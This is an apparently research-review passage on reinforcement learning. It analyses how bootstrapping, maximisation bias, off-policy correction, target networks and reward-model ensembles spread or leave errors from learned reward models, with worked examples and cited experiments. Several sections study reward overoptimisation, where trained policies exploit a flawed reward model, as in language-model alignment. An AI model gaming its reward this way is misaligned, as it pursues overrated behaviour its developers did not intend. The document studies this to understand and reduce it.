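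Amortila and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could do better than LSTD. They compared methods by approximation factor, the method's error divided by the smallest error that the features allow. They gave every method unlimited data, so the factor measures only what more data can't fix. LSTD's factor is at most

$$\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{\gamma\,\|\Pi P\|}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

where ‖ΠP‖ measures how strongly errors in states that are rare in the data can affect the estimates for common ones. It is infinite if, for example, the only state in the data always leads to one that never appears there. They then proved that when the factor is large, no method can improve on it by more than about a factor of 2 across all problems with the same σ and ‖ΠP‖ (or, in some settings, the same ratio of the two).

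For the case in which the method has access only to features, not states, their proof compares two tasks. Every state in both tasks has the same feature, so the method can only estimate a single value for all states. In task A, a step with reward 1 leads to a state where every reward is 0 from then on, so the two states have values 1 and 0. In task B, every state has the same value, and half of all steps give a reward of 1 and half give 0, indefinitely. If the data for task A contain its two states equally often, a dataset of separate steps looks identical for both tasks, because half the rewards are 1, half are 0, and the feature never changes.

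At γ = 0.99, the correct value in task B is 0.5/0.01 = 50. Because 50 fits task B perfectly, any other estimate has an infinite approximation factor there. In task A, the best single number is 0.5, with a typical error of 0.5. An estimate of 50 has a typical error of 49.5, so its approximation factor is 99. LSTD returns 50 in task A, and so must any other method that returns 50 in task B.

The best possible factor depends on what the data contain and on how one measures the error:

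| What the method can observe | Average error over the data | Largest error in any state |
|---|---|---|
| Some states are missing | Can be infinite; LSTD is near-optimal | Can be infinite; LSTD is near-optimal |
| Every state appears, but only its features are visible | Can be infinite; LSTD is near-optimal | 2/(1 − γ), which LSTD can miss |
| Every state appears and is identifiable | 1 | 1 |

When LSTD isn't the best choice, the better method builds a small model with a separate entry for each distinct list of features. In the two-state example, given some data from both states, it would learn e for state 1 and 0 for state 2, however uneven the mix. Amortila and colleagues warn that this method needs far more data, because the model grows with the number of distinct lists. It would be useless for long texts, which almost never repeat.

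These results assume a dataset of separate steps, each with a state, a reward and a next state. Monte Carlo can't compute a return from such data, so the results don't show that it and TD perform equally well. Given complete episodes from task A, Monte Carlo would average returns of 1 and 0 to get 0.5, the best possible estimate. So part of the error that people attribute to bootstrapping comes from having only fragments of episodes, and complete episodes from the right policy would remove that part.

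### Monte Carlo with another policy's data

However, complete episodes usually come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. In the two-state example, the agent has only one possible action, so any recorded return is correct for any policy. In general, a return from an old policy measures how good that policy was.

*Importance weighting* corrects for this. It multiplies each return by the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to the actions taken:

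$$\rho = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where μ is the policy that collected the data and π is the one to evaluate. The weights average exactly 1, and the weighted returns average to the correct value for π (given the reward model's scores), provided that μ sometimes takes every action that π does. The difficulty is their variance.

Suppose μ chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and π picks the first action about 66% of the time. That is a mild difference. At each step the ratio is 1.32 or 0.68, and the average of its square, its *second moment*, is 1.1. Over independent steps the second moments multiply:

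| Steps in the episode | Second moment of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 117 |
| 100 | 13,800 |

After 100 steps the median weight is about 0.005, and a few episodes with huge weights dominate the average. By a rough estimate, 13,800 of these episodes are worth one on-policy episode. The weights multiply the reward model's errors along with the true rewards. The expected reward error is the same as on-policy, but a single overrated response with a large weight can dominate the estimate from any realistic dataset.

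TD needs only one ratio per update, for the next action, so its weights don't multiply across an episode, but even a single ratio can make it diverge. Che and colleagues evaluated a human player's policy in a four-room maze, using data from an agent that moved at random. With ordinary one-step weights, TD sometimes bootstrapped from extremely large values and diverged. Dividing the weights by their sum prevented this.

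But one-step weights correct only the choice of next action, not which states appear in the data or how often. In the two-state example every ratio is already 1, and TD still diverges. The lecture slides separate the problem of correcting the targets (the future) from that of correcting the mix of states (the present), and describe the first as the easy one. Correcting the mix of states requires estimates of how often each policy visits each state, which Che and colleagues describe as a source of high variance and bias.

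With off-policy data, unweighted Monte Carlo evaluates the wrong policy, weighted Monte Carlo may need an impractical number of episodes, and TD may enlarge the reward error. When the agent can collect fresh episodes with its current policy, every weight is 1 and Monte Carlo has none of these problems.

### Target networks and larger models

Deep Q-learning has long used a *target network*, a frozen copy of the value function that supplies the estimates in the targets. The algorithm updates the main copy many times, then copies its weights to the frozen one. This keeps the targets from changing after every update.

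For linear features, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that TD with and without a target network are both iterative methods for solving the same equations, Aw = b. The target network changes the updates but not the solution. In the two-state example with data from state 1 only, fitting the frozen target completely gives w = e + 2γ × (old w) after each refresh. At γ = 0.49, w still converges to 50e, and above γ = 0.5 it still diverges.

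A target network can even make training less stable. Wu and colleagues show that if some features are redundant, more updates between target refreshes can cause divergence. They also give examples where TD converges but fitting each frozen target completely doesn't. In other examples, the reverse is true.

*Over-parameterisation* here means having more parameters than distinct data points. Che and colleagues prove that combining it with a target network makes TD converge if the data cover every state and the algorithm waits long enough between refreshes. Over-parameterisation alone isn't enough, as Baird's example shows. With that many parameters, the model can match every frozen target exactly, so each refresh works like a sweep through a table. The final estimates are therefore the tabular values (I − γP)⁻¹(r + e), regardless of the mix of states in the data.

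Using a target network and enough parameters to fit each state separately removes the enlargement, but not the reward error. In the two-state example with 80% of the data from state 1 and γ = 0.99, TD with one weight learns values of 50e for state 1 and 100e for state 2. With the target network and enough parameters, it learns e and 0.

The guarantee can fail if the data leave states out, because the model then has to extrapolate to a next state that it never trains on. Che and colleagues require that this extrapolation doesn't enlarge the estimates. The two-state example without data from state 2 violates this condition, because the estimate for state 2 is always twice the estimate for state 1. Complete episodes satisfy it for policy evaluation when normalised importance weights correct for the actions, because every next state except the last is also a training state. The theorem gives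 the last state a value of zero, which is correct if the episode ended there but wrong if the recording stopped early.

Other methods guarantee convergence by different means, and they differ in what they do to the reward error:

| Method | What it adds | Effect on the reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient TD | Updates that follow the gradient of a fixed objective | Same solution as TD |
| Residual gradient | Minimises the squared gap between estimates and targets | Different solution, sometimes a worse one |
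| Ridge regularisation with a target network | A penalty on large weights | Depends on the size of the penalty |
| Truncation with a target network | A cap on the estimates | Can't exceed the cap |

*Online Off-policy Prediction* (2018) explains that gradient TD is stable off-policy and converges to TD's solution when TD has one. Gradient TD therefore leaves a reward error of 50e in that solution unchanged. It can also be slow. The rates Che and colleagues calculated for Baird's problem imply that one version needs about 150,000 updates to halve its error.

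Baird proposed the residual gradient as a remedy. For the 80% case in the two-state table, it gives −0.5e where TD gives 50e, so it avoids the enlargement but gets the sign wrong. When next states are random, the unbiased version needs two independently sampled next states from the same starting point, as Bertsekas explains for a closely related method. A simulator can supply both samples, but a log of past episodes normally can't.

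Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, prove that several off-policy algorithms converge with a ridge penalty. A penalty barely large enough for convergence can still greatly enlarge a reward error. With data from state 1 only and γ = 0.6, a penalty of size ρ gives w = e / (1 + ρ − 2γ), which is 10e at ρ = 0.3 and 1.25e at ρ = 1. But a large penalty also shrinks the estimates of real rewards, and Che and colleagues cite a result that the penalised solution can be less accurate than setting every weight to zero.

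*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) proves a similar guarantee for linear Q-learning with a cap on the estimates. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so 100 is a natural cap. With this cap, the estimates cannot grow without bound, but they can still have large errors.

The guarantees are weaker for neural networks. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) shows that a target network can make off-policy TD converge with a nonlinear value function, under some regularity conditions and with a well-chosen interval between refreshes. Even when TD converges, it can greatly enlarge a reward error. The two-state example converges at γ = 0.49 but turns a reward error of e into a value error of 50e.

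## Theory of maximisation: how choosing the best-looking action adds error

The policy was fixed in the examples so far, but training moves it towards actions with high estimated values. An estimate can be high because the action is good or because the estimate is wrong, so picking the highest of several estimates tends to pick an upward error, even if the errors average to zero.

People often merge two problems here. *Exploitation* means that the policy finds behaviour the reward model overrates. *Overestimation* means that the critic predicts more reward than the policy goes on to collect, even with the reward model doing the scoring. Together they make up the critic's whole error:

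$$\hat V - V_{\text{true}} = \underbrace{(\hat V - V_{\text{reward model}})}_{\text{overestimation}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{reward model}} - V_{\text{true}})}_{\text{reward error}}$$

Suppose every state offers ten actions, none of which ever earns any true reward, and γ = 0.99. Errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 can be in the reward model's scores or in the critic's estimates:

| Where the errors are | Critic's estimate | Return according to the reward model | True return |
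|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Critic only (Q-learning) | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward model is wrong, the critic's prediction of 8.2 is correct for the rewards it learned from, and a Monte Carlo estimate would also be 8.2. Developers can detect critic errors by running the policy and adding up the reward model's scores. This check can't detect exploitation of the reward model, because that requires a more accurate judge.

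### Exploitation without a critic

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse exploitation with no value estimates at all. They assume that training finds the exact best policy for a reward r, minus a penalty of weight β on drift from the starting model (measured by KL divergence). That policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

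so an error of e in a response's score multiplies its weight by $e^{e/\beta}$, where the base is the usual constant 2.718.

Suppose the reward model correctly scores 99% of the starting model's responses as 1. The other 1% are worth 0, but the reward model scores them as 2.

| Penalty β | Share of flawed responses after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

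Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the resulting loss grows exponentially with the reward error and with 1/β. In this example, the odds of a flawed response grow exponentially, but the loss levels off near 1 once almost every response is flawed.

### How far the maximum overshoots

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much a maximum overestimates. Suppose a state has m actions with the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and uniform on [−ε, ε]. Rescale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. The largest is below x only if all m are below x, which has probability xᵐ, so the largest averages m/(m + 1). Undoing the rescaling gives

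$$E[\text{largest error}] = 2\varepsilon\,\frac{m}{m+1} - \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With ε = 0.1, the bias is 0.033 for two actions, 0.082 for ten and 0.098 for a hundred.

The bias is largest when all actions have equal true values. If the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε, errors cannot change which action looks best, and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves lead to almost equally good places, and a small one in games, where few moves are good.

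The independence assumption is doubtful. *ADDQ* (2025), a paper on a variant of Q-learning, points out that the quantities Q-learning maximises over are clearly not independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver prove a weaker result without assuming independence. If the actions have equal true values and the errors at a state sum to zero, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error and m is the number of actions. For ten actions with a typical error of 0.058 (the figure for ε = 0.1), the maximum is too high by at least 0.019.

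Q-learning puts the maximum into its targets, so the bias enters again at every *backup*, the step that passes value from one state to the state before it. In the ten-action example, let c = 0.082 and let v be the average of the highest estimate in a state. Each action's target is γ times the highest estimate in the next state, and the maximum over new approximation errors adds c:

$$v = c + \gamma v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} = 8.2$$

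This is a worst case, in which the actions are always equally good and the approximation errors never shrink. If Q-learning stores its values in a table and its learning rates decrease suitably, random errors average out and it converges to the correct values for the rewards it receives.

A bias that builds up with distance from a reward can make states further from the reward look better than closer ones. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The last action before the goal is worth 1, and the one before that is worth 0.99. With an upward error c of 0.082 in the target, the earlier action's estimate is 0.99 × 1.082 = 1.07, which is higher than the last action's value. Thrun and Schwartz show that if the maximal bias repeats along the path, Q-learning should fail in this way whenever γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.924 here.

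They also found that long paths require very accurate estimates. With five actions and a 60-step path to the goal, ε must be below about 0.0094 whatever the discount factor. In their simulated robot task, which also had five actions, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one type of neural network, the estimates often exceeded their correct values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

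### One greedy step or many

Monte Carlo evaluation followed by one greedy step takes a maximum only at the end. The algorithm estimates each action's value under the policy that collected the data, then switches to the action with the highest estimate in every state. In the ten-action example, the chosen action's estimate is 0.082 too high, but the algorithm never uses it as a target for another estimate. The new policy can still choose badly in many states, and those mistakes can add up when it runs.

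Thrun and Schwartz suggested that TD with λ above 0 should overestimate less, because real rewards replace some of the estimates. In the ten-action example, the average highest estimate is

$$v = c\left(1 + \frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

which is 8.2 at λ = 0, 0.89 at λ = 0.9, 0.49 at λ = 0.95 and 0.082 at λ = 1. The formula assumes the same ε throughout. Monte Carlo returns are noisier, so ε may well be larger at λ = 1, but it would have to be 100 times larger to cancel the advantage over λ = 0.

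Bootstrapping alone doesn't cause this accumulation. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, trained a critic by bootstrapping, but only to evaluate the policy that had collected the data. They then improved the policy once, keeping it close to the recorded behaviour. They compared this one-step method with a multi-step version, which evaluates the new policy on the same data and improves it again, and an iterative version, which alternates tiny updates to the critic and the policy. The tests used D4RL, a set of benchmark datasets that consists largely of recordings of simulated robots:

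| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, moderately good policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, moderately good policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, also found that evaluating once was competitive on part of D4RL.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute much of the damage in the repeated versions to *iterative error exploitation*. If the critic's error in each one-step update depends on the data and not on the policy, these errors act as false rewards, adding up along a policy's path exactly as a reward model's errors do. Each round of improvement moves the policy towards the largest positive errors, which tend to be where data are scarce.

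They illustrate the problem with a grid in which all the errors are reward errors. One state has a reward of 1, and the many bad states have random rewards that average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A bad state that appears in the data once has a 31% chance of showing a positive reward and a 7% chance of showing a reward above 1. The one-step policy performed best because further rounds steered the policy towards overrated states.

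By the definitions above, this is exploitation. A Monte Carlo method that kept improving its policy against the same wrong rewards would also steer the policy towards the overrated states. The one-step method limits the damage by optimising less, much as a larger β does. Online Q-learning can correct such errors with fresh data, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues note, but not when the errors come from a frozen reward model.

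On random data, repeated improvement did better than optimising less, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect the same wherever the data cover the states and actions well. Repeated improvement spreads errors further, but it also spreads real information about rewards.

A method can also improve a policy several times without passing every improvement back to the critic. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, trained chains of four policies, each held close to the one before. Only the first policy chose the actions in the critic's targets. Over a range of fairly large total step sizes on nine D4RL tasks, the last policy averaged 79.9, against 41.9 for a single policy that took the whole step at once. Splitting the step also kept the first policy closer to the recorded actions, so the critic may have had better targets. In a control experiment,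 holding the later policies close to the first one, rather than each to the one before, worked about equally well on average.

### Double Q-learning and the lower of two critics

Q-learning overestimates because it selects an action and evaluates it with the same estimates. *Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, selecting with one and evaluating with the other:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a} Q_1(s',a)\big)$$

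Suppose Q₁ selects the action and Q₂ estimates its value. If their errors are independent and average to zero, the error in Q₂ for the selected action also averages to zero. Van Hasselt and colleagues added this idea to deep Q-learning, using the existing target network as Q₂.

They tested it on 49 Atari games, using each game's own score as the reward. Ordinary deep Q-learning overestimated values in all 49. In two of them, *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. The double version was much more stable, and its median score was 114.7, compared with 93.5 for the ordinary version, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester 100. Both versions contain all three parts of the deadly triad, so the researchers concluded that the maximum had caused the instability.

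Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) found in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this version didn't work when a separate policy network chose the actions. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

The lower estimate can be too low. In the ten-action example, if the policy takes the action the first critic scores highest and the critics' errors are independent, the lower estimate averages 0.0015 below the true value. With two actions, it averages 0.017 below, which accumulates to about 1.7 at γ = 0.99. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) proposes a correction for this kind of underestimation.

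Neither method removes a systematic reward error. Suppose an episode ends after one choice, and the true values of actions A and B are 1.0 and 0.8. The reward model scores A correctly but gives B 1.3. Two partly trained critics estimate A at 0.95 and 1.05, and B at 1.40 and 1.25.

| Method | Action chosen | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic alone | B | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Double Q-learning (first critic selects) | B | 1.25 | 0.80 |
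| Lower of the two critics | B | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Monte Carlo return | B | 1.30 | 0.80 |

With more training, every estimate of B approaches 1.30, as the critics' own errors disappear and the reward model's error of 0.5 remains. Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates doesn't remove this remaining error, because it only reduces the estimated value of actions on which the critics disagree, and critics that learn from the same reward model will eventually agree about B.

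### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* of reward models might disagree about B even if two critics wouldn't. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

The first test used three ways of combining reward models' scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, with a quarter of the training labels flipped. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation, but taking the mean didn't. All three raised final quality by up to about 75% over the average single reward model. In PPO training, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

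The design of this experiment favours ensembles because a larger reward model both produced the training preferences and graded the results, so there was no human bias for all five models to learn. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each, so that they could compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

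Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members had different pretraining. The reward models picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with the starting model's summary. It scored the chosen summary higher 90% of the time for an ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% for one with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. The researchers also had to keep each model's scores centred near zero, because training on comparisons does not fix their absolute level and the minimum or median across an ensemble would otherwise be meaningless.

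But even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining, they all shared some errors. When the policy was trained for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded general quality, and became shorter and less specific when it rewarded factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move the policy to responses so unlike the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

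Adding models to an ensemble doesn't remove a bias they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy that the members' average bias would produce. Suppose each model overrates long answers by 0.3 and has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to 0.22, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.05, but long answers keep their 0.3 advantage. Taking the lowest of five scores doesn't remove the advantage either, because it lowers the scores of long and short answers by the same average amount, about 0.58.

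*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with language models as judges. The researchers trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the combined verdicts of several models as the reward. This reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising.

### Actions that the data don't contain

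The Thrun–Schwartz calculation treats all actions alike, but with a fixed dataset the errors are usually largest for actions that don't appear in the data. Q-learning's maximum includes these actions, and the critic's extrapolated estimates for them can be far too high. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) calls the resulting error *bootstrapping error*.

The paper separates the total error of the estimates after round k of training, ζₖ = |Qₖ − Q\*|, from the new error in that round, δₖ, which is the gap between Qₖ and its exact one-step target. Q\* is the value of acting optimally. The two errors are related by

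$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big]$$

Training keeps δ small for recorded actions. But the maximum on the right also covers unrecorded actions, so a large error on one of them can enter the estimates for well-recorded actions in earlier states.

Suppose action B never appears in a dataset. Its true value is 1, like that of the other actions in its state, but the network estimates it at 5. Q-learning uses 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 as the target for an action leading to that state, and the estimate ten steps earlier is about 4.5. The dataset has no outcomes for B that could correct the error. Monte Carlo evaluation would not use B's estimate in its targets, but an unrestricted greedy step afterwards would still choose B, so one-step methods also restrict the policy to actions like the recorded ones.

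The 2019 paper's remedy is to let the policy choose only actions that appear in the data, however rarely. This allows more improvement than matching how often each action occurs, because a good action may be rare. Pessimistic offline algorithms instead lower the value estimates of actions that the data don't cover.

Missing data can make value estimates unreliable even when the targets don't maximise over unseen actions. In *Qgraph-Bounded Q-Learning*, Hoppe and Toussaint (2020) trained small critics on every combination of four recorded steps, with ten random seeds for each, using only recorded actions in the targets. Estimates for steps that ended an episode were almost perfect. Estimates varied much more between seeds when a step led to a state with no recorded continuation, such as one where the recording had stopped early. The target for such a step depends on an estimate that training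 never updates directly. Estimates varied most for closed loops with no path to an ending, although the correct values for these loops can be calculated exactly.

A learned reward adds its own error to the critic's. Suppose the agent can now try B, and the reward model, which has never scored anything like it, gives it 3. New data lowers the critic's estimate of B from 5 to 3, but B's true value is 1. This removes the critic's error of 2 but leaves the reward model's error of 2, and the policy still selects B. With a fixed dataset, the reward model never scores B, and the critic must extrapolate B's value from the reward model's scores for other actions.

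Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how unfamiliar a response is to a single reward model. They take the list of numbers z that the model computes just before its final score, and calculate

$$U = b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}$$

where M summarises the same numbers for all the responses in the preference data and b sets the scale. U is small for a response like those in the data and large for an unusual one. Under idealised assumptions, including an infinitely wide network, it bounds the reward error up to a constant. It can be large even where every member of an ensemble would make the same mistake, so it could flag B. It is less useful against a bias that the human raters shared. If they often saw and preferred flattering answers, such answers are familiar to the reward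 model, and U is small for them.

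## Controlled experiments: bootstrapping and Monte Carlo in simulated environments

The most direct test of the claim would give two agents the same flawed reward model, let one bootstrap and the other learn from complete returns, and compare how much true reward each loses. Several experiments in simulated environments come close to this. Some of the results that look worst for bootstrapping have other possible explanations.

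### A noisier reward in a maze

In *TD or not TD*, agents explore a maze in a 3D video game and collect health kits. An agent loses 6 units of health every 8 steps, a kit restores 20, and health can't exceed 100. The researchers tried two rewards. The first was 1 for each kit and 0 otherwise. The second was the change in health divided by 30. It is noisier because a kit adds 0.67 if the agent has 60 units of health but only 0.17 if it has 95, and every eighth step subtracts 0.2.

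The Monte Carlo agent learned to predict the plain sum of the next 32 rewards, along with the sums for several shorter stretches. Some bootstrapping agents used Q-learning, and others used A3C, which trains a policy and a critic together. Their targets combined up to 5 or 20 real rewards with a value estimate. Each agent's score was its health at the end of an episode. With the first reward, the Monte Carlo agent and the 20-step agents scored within 4% of each other. With the noisier reward, the Monte Carlo agent stayed within 1% of its earlier score, while the bootstrapping agents did markedly worse, especially those with 5-step targets.

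The researchers concluded that Monte Carlo training is more robust to noisy rewards. But the noisier reward is accurate, because it measures the change in health exactly and they scored the agents by health.

Much of the noise is also predictable, and its timing happens to favor the Monte Carlo agent. The agent chose its moves using predictions for the next 8, 16 and 32 steps. Any stretch of 8, 16 or 32 steps contains one, two or four of the regular health losses, respectively, so the losses add about the same amount to every target of the same length. A 5-step stretch contains either one loss or none, depending on where it starts.

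The Monte Carlo agent also had a 32-step limit, while the bootstrapping agents had no cut-off. When the researchers gave the Q-learning agents longer targets, which makes them more like Monte Carlo agents without a cut-off, scores peaked at 20 steps and then fell. The Monte Carlo agent also got worse with a horizon beyond 32 steps. The agent that coped well with noise had both Monte Carlo targets and a short horizon, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing a TD agent with a fixed horizon, like the one De Asis and colleagues later proposed, could have separated them.

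The researchers' own explanation for Monte Carlo's good results in the 3D game is that its targets are better for learning to see. To test this, they trained the image-processing layers of a network with one type of target, froze those layers, and retrained the rest with either type. The task was a combat game, and the score was the number of monsters killed:

| Image layers trained with | Rest retrained with 20-step Q-learning | Rest retrained with Monte Carlo |
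|---|---|---|
| 20-step Q-learning | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| Monte Carlo | 31.8 | 35.2 |

The image layers mattered far more than the method that used them afterwards. If this also explains the robustness to noise, it may matter less for a language model, which has learned most of its features before reinforcement learning begins.

Each score in the study is an average over three training runs. The researchers took the best of 24 evaluations from each run, which would hide a collapse late in training.

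### When the only reward comes at the end

The same study has a result that looks bad for Monte Carlo. The researchers changed the maze so that the episode ended when the agent had collected one kit, or two:

| Agent | Ends at the first kit | Ends at the second kit |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 32 steps | 43.3 | 64.0 |
| Q-learning, 20-step | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Q-learning, 5-step | 74.3 | 71.3 |
| A3C, 20-step | 64.7 | 58.2 |
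| A3C, 5-step | 61.1 | 52.3 |

In the first version, the only reward comes at the very end, as it usually does in language-model training. The Monte Carlo agent's targets are sums over a fixed number of steps, and the training procedure skips sums that run into the end of the episode. According to the researchers, the final reward therefore contributed to only one update per episode, whereas with TD it contributed to every update. A complete return avoids this problem because it includes the final reward at every step. The 43.3 is a result of the cut-off, so it doesn't show that Monte Carlo methods are a poor choice when the only reward comes at the end, and it is weak evidence about REINFORCE or GRPO.

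The researchers suspect that the same problem partly explains the Monte Carlo agent's poor scores on some Atari games. In *Beam Rider* it scored 1,839, against 9,088 for 20-step Q-learning. The results varied a lot, though, and in *Seaquest* the Monte Carlo agent scored higher, with 12,708 against 4,276.

### How often the deadly triad causes trouble

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* measures how often deep Q-learning's estimates go wrong when the rewards are correct. The researchers ran 336 settings three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of over 57,000 runs. They varied the number of real rewards before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network, how strongly training favoured stored steps with large errors, and the method for choosing and evaluating the next action in the target.

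"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. It called estimates beyond that bound *soft divergence*. The same check is useful when a reward model supplies the rewards, as long as its outputs stay in that range. A larger estimate must then contain critic error, even if the reward model is also wrong.

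With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs went past the limit. The rate depended on each part of the triad:

| What the researchers changed | Share of Q-learning runs beyond 100 |
|---|---|
| Real rewards before bootstrapping: from 1 to 10 | 94% → 21% |
| Preference for steps with large errors: from none to strong | 52% → 77% |
| Network: from small to larger | 53% → 67% |

The effect of network size surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables. But it is consistent with the theorem of Che and colleagues, which requires a target network as well as a large model. Plain Q-learning had no target network in these experiments. With double Q-learning, which did have one, the rate was about 10% for every network size.

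The study also tested a version that corrects for overestimation but still bootstraps from the network it is updating. Its rate was 33%, roughly midway between the other two. So the maximum over actions and bootstrapping from a constantly changing network each caused part of the problem.

No run diverged to infinity. Estimates often rose past a million early in training, then typically came back below 100. Agents with impossible value estimates tended to play worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well because their estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

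The best overall setting combined 10-step targets with a large network, plain Q-learning and uniform sampling of stored steps. The longer targets helped even though their extra rewards came from actions that older policies had chosen. The runs lasted only about 20 million frames, so their results are better evidence about early training than about final performance.

Because all these errors arose with correct rewards, an experiment that finds large value errors under a flawed reward model needs a matching run with correct rewards to show that the reward model caused them.

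### Errors that spread through a wall

Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* that bootstrapping can spread errors even when the data is on-policy, the rewards are correct, and the policy is fixed, so there is no maximisation.

One example has two rooms separated by a solid wall. One room contains rewards and the other contains none, so the true value jumps at the wall. A neural network tends to give nearby positions similar values, so it smooths over the jump. Both bootstrapping and Monte Carlo therefore overestimate the value of positions next to the wall in the room without rewards.

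With Monte Carlo, the error stays in that narrow strip, because the targets for the rest of the room are real returns of zero. With TD, a position one step from the strip gets a target that includes the strip's inflated value. That position's estimate rises and becomes part of the target for positions further away, so the error spreads over a much larger part of the room. Penedones and colleagues call this *leakage*.

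Whether TD or Monte Carlo was more accurate depended on the task and the amount of data. In a set of small mazes with 5 to 100 training episodes, TD was usually more accurate with few episodes and Monte Carlo with many. Monte Carlo was consistently better on a task where a car has to climb a steep hill, while TD did well on four Atari games at every amount of data tested. Intermediate values of λ didn't resolve the conflict either, since λ = 0.75 was among the best choices in the mazes where leakage was worst but was the worst choice on Atari.

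Monte Carlo keeps errors from the network's smoothing local, but it doesn't do the same for a reward model's errors. If the reward model set rewards too high in the strip next to the wall, an agent that wandered into the strip would collect those false rewards, and Monte Carlo would correctly include them in the value of every position that leads there.

A reward model could still make leakage worse by adding jumps that the true values don't have. If it overestimated rewards throughout one sealed room, the network would smooth over the new jump, and TD could then spread the error through the room next door. Penedones and colleagues didn't test this case.

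To address this, they check each TD target against Monte Carlo estimates. They train three networks on complete returns and use the spread of the predictions to calculate a 95% interval for each state. The algorithm uses the TD target if it falls inside the interval and the interval's midpoint otherwise. Across ten test problems, this usually performed close to the better of TD and Monte Carlo. This check can't detect reward errors, however, because the complete returns contain the same false rewards.

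### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

In the experiments so far, the agents received rewards directly from the environment. Preference-based reinforcement learning is closer to alignment training, because the agent learns from a reward model fitted to comparisons. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for this kind of learning in simulated robots. A simulated teacher compares pairs of short clips using a true reward that the agent never sees, and researchers can make the teacher err in specific ways.

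One teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close comparisons. A third is short-sighted and gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the weight, so this teacher systematically undervalues the start of the clip.

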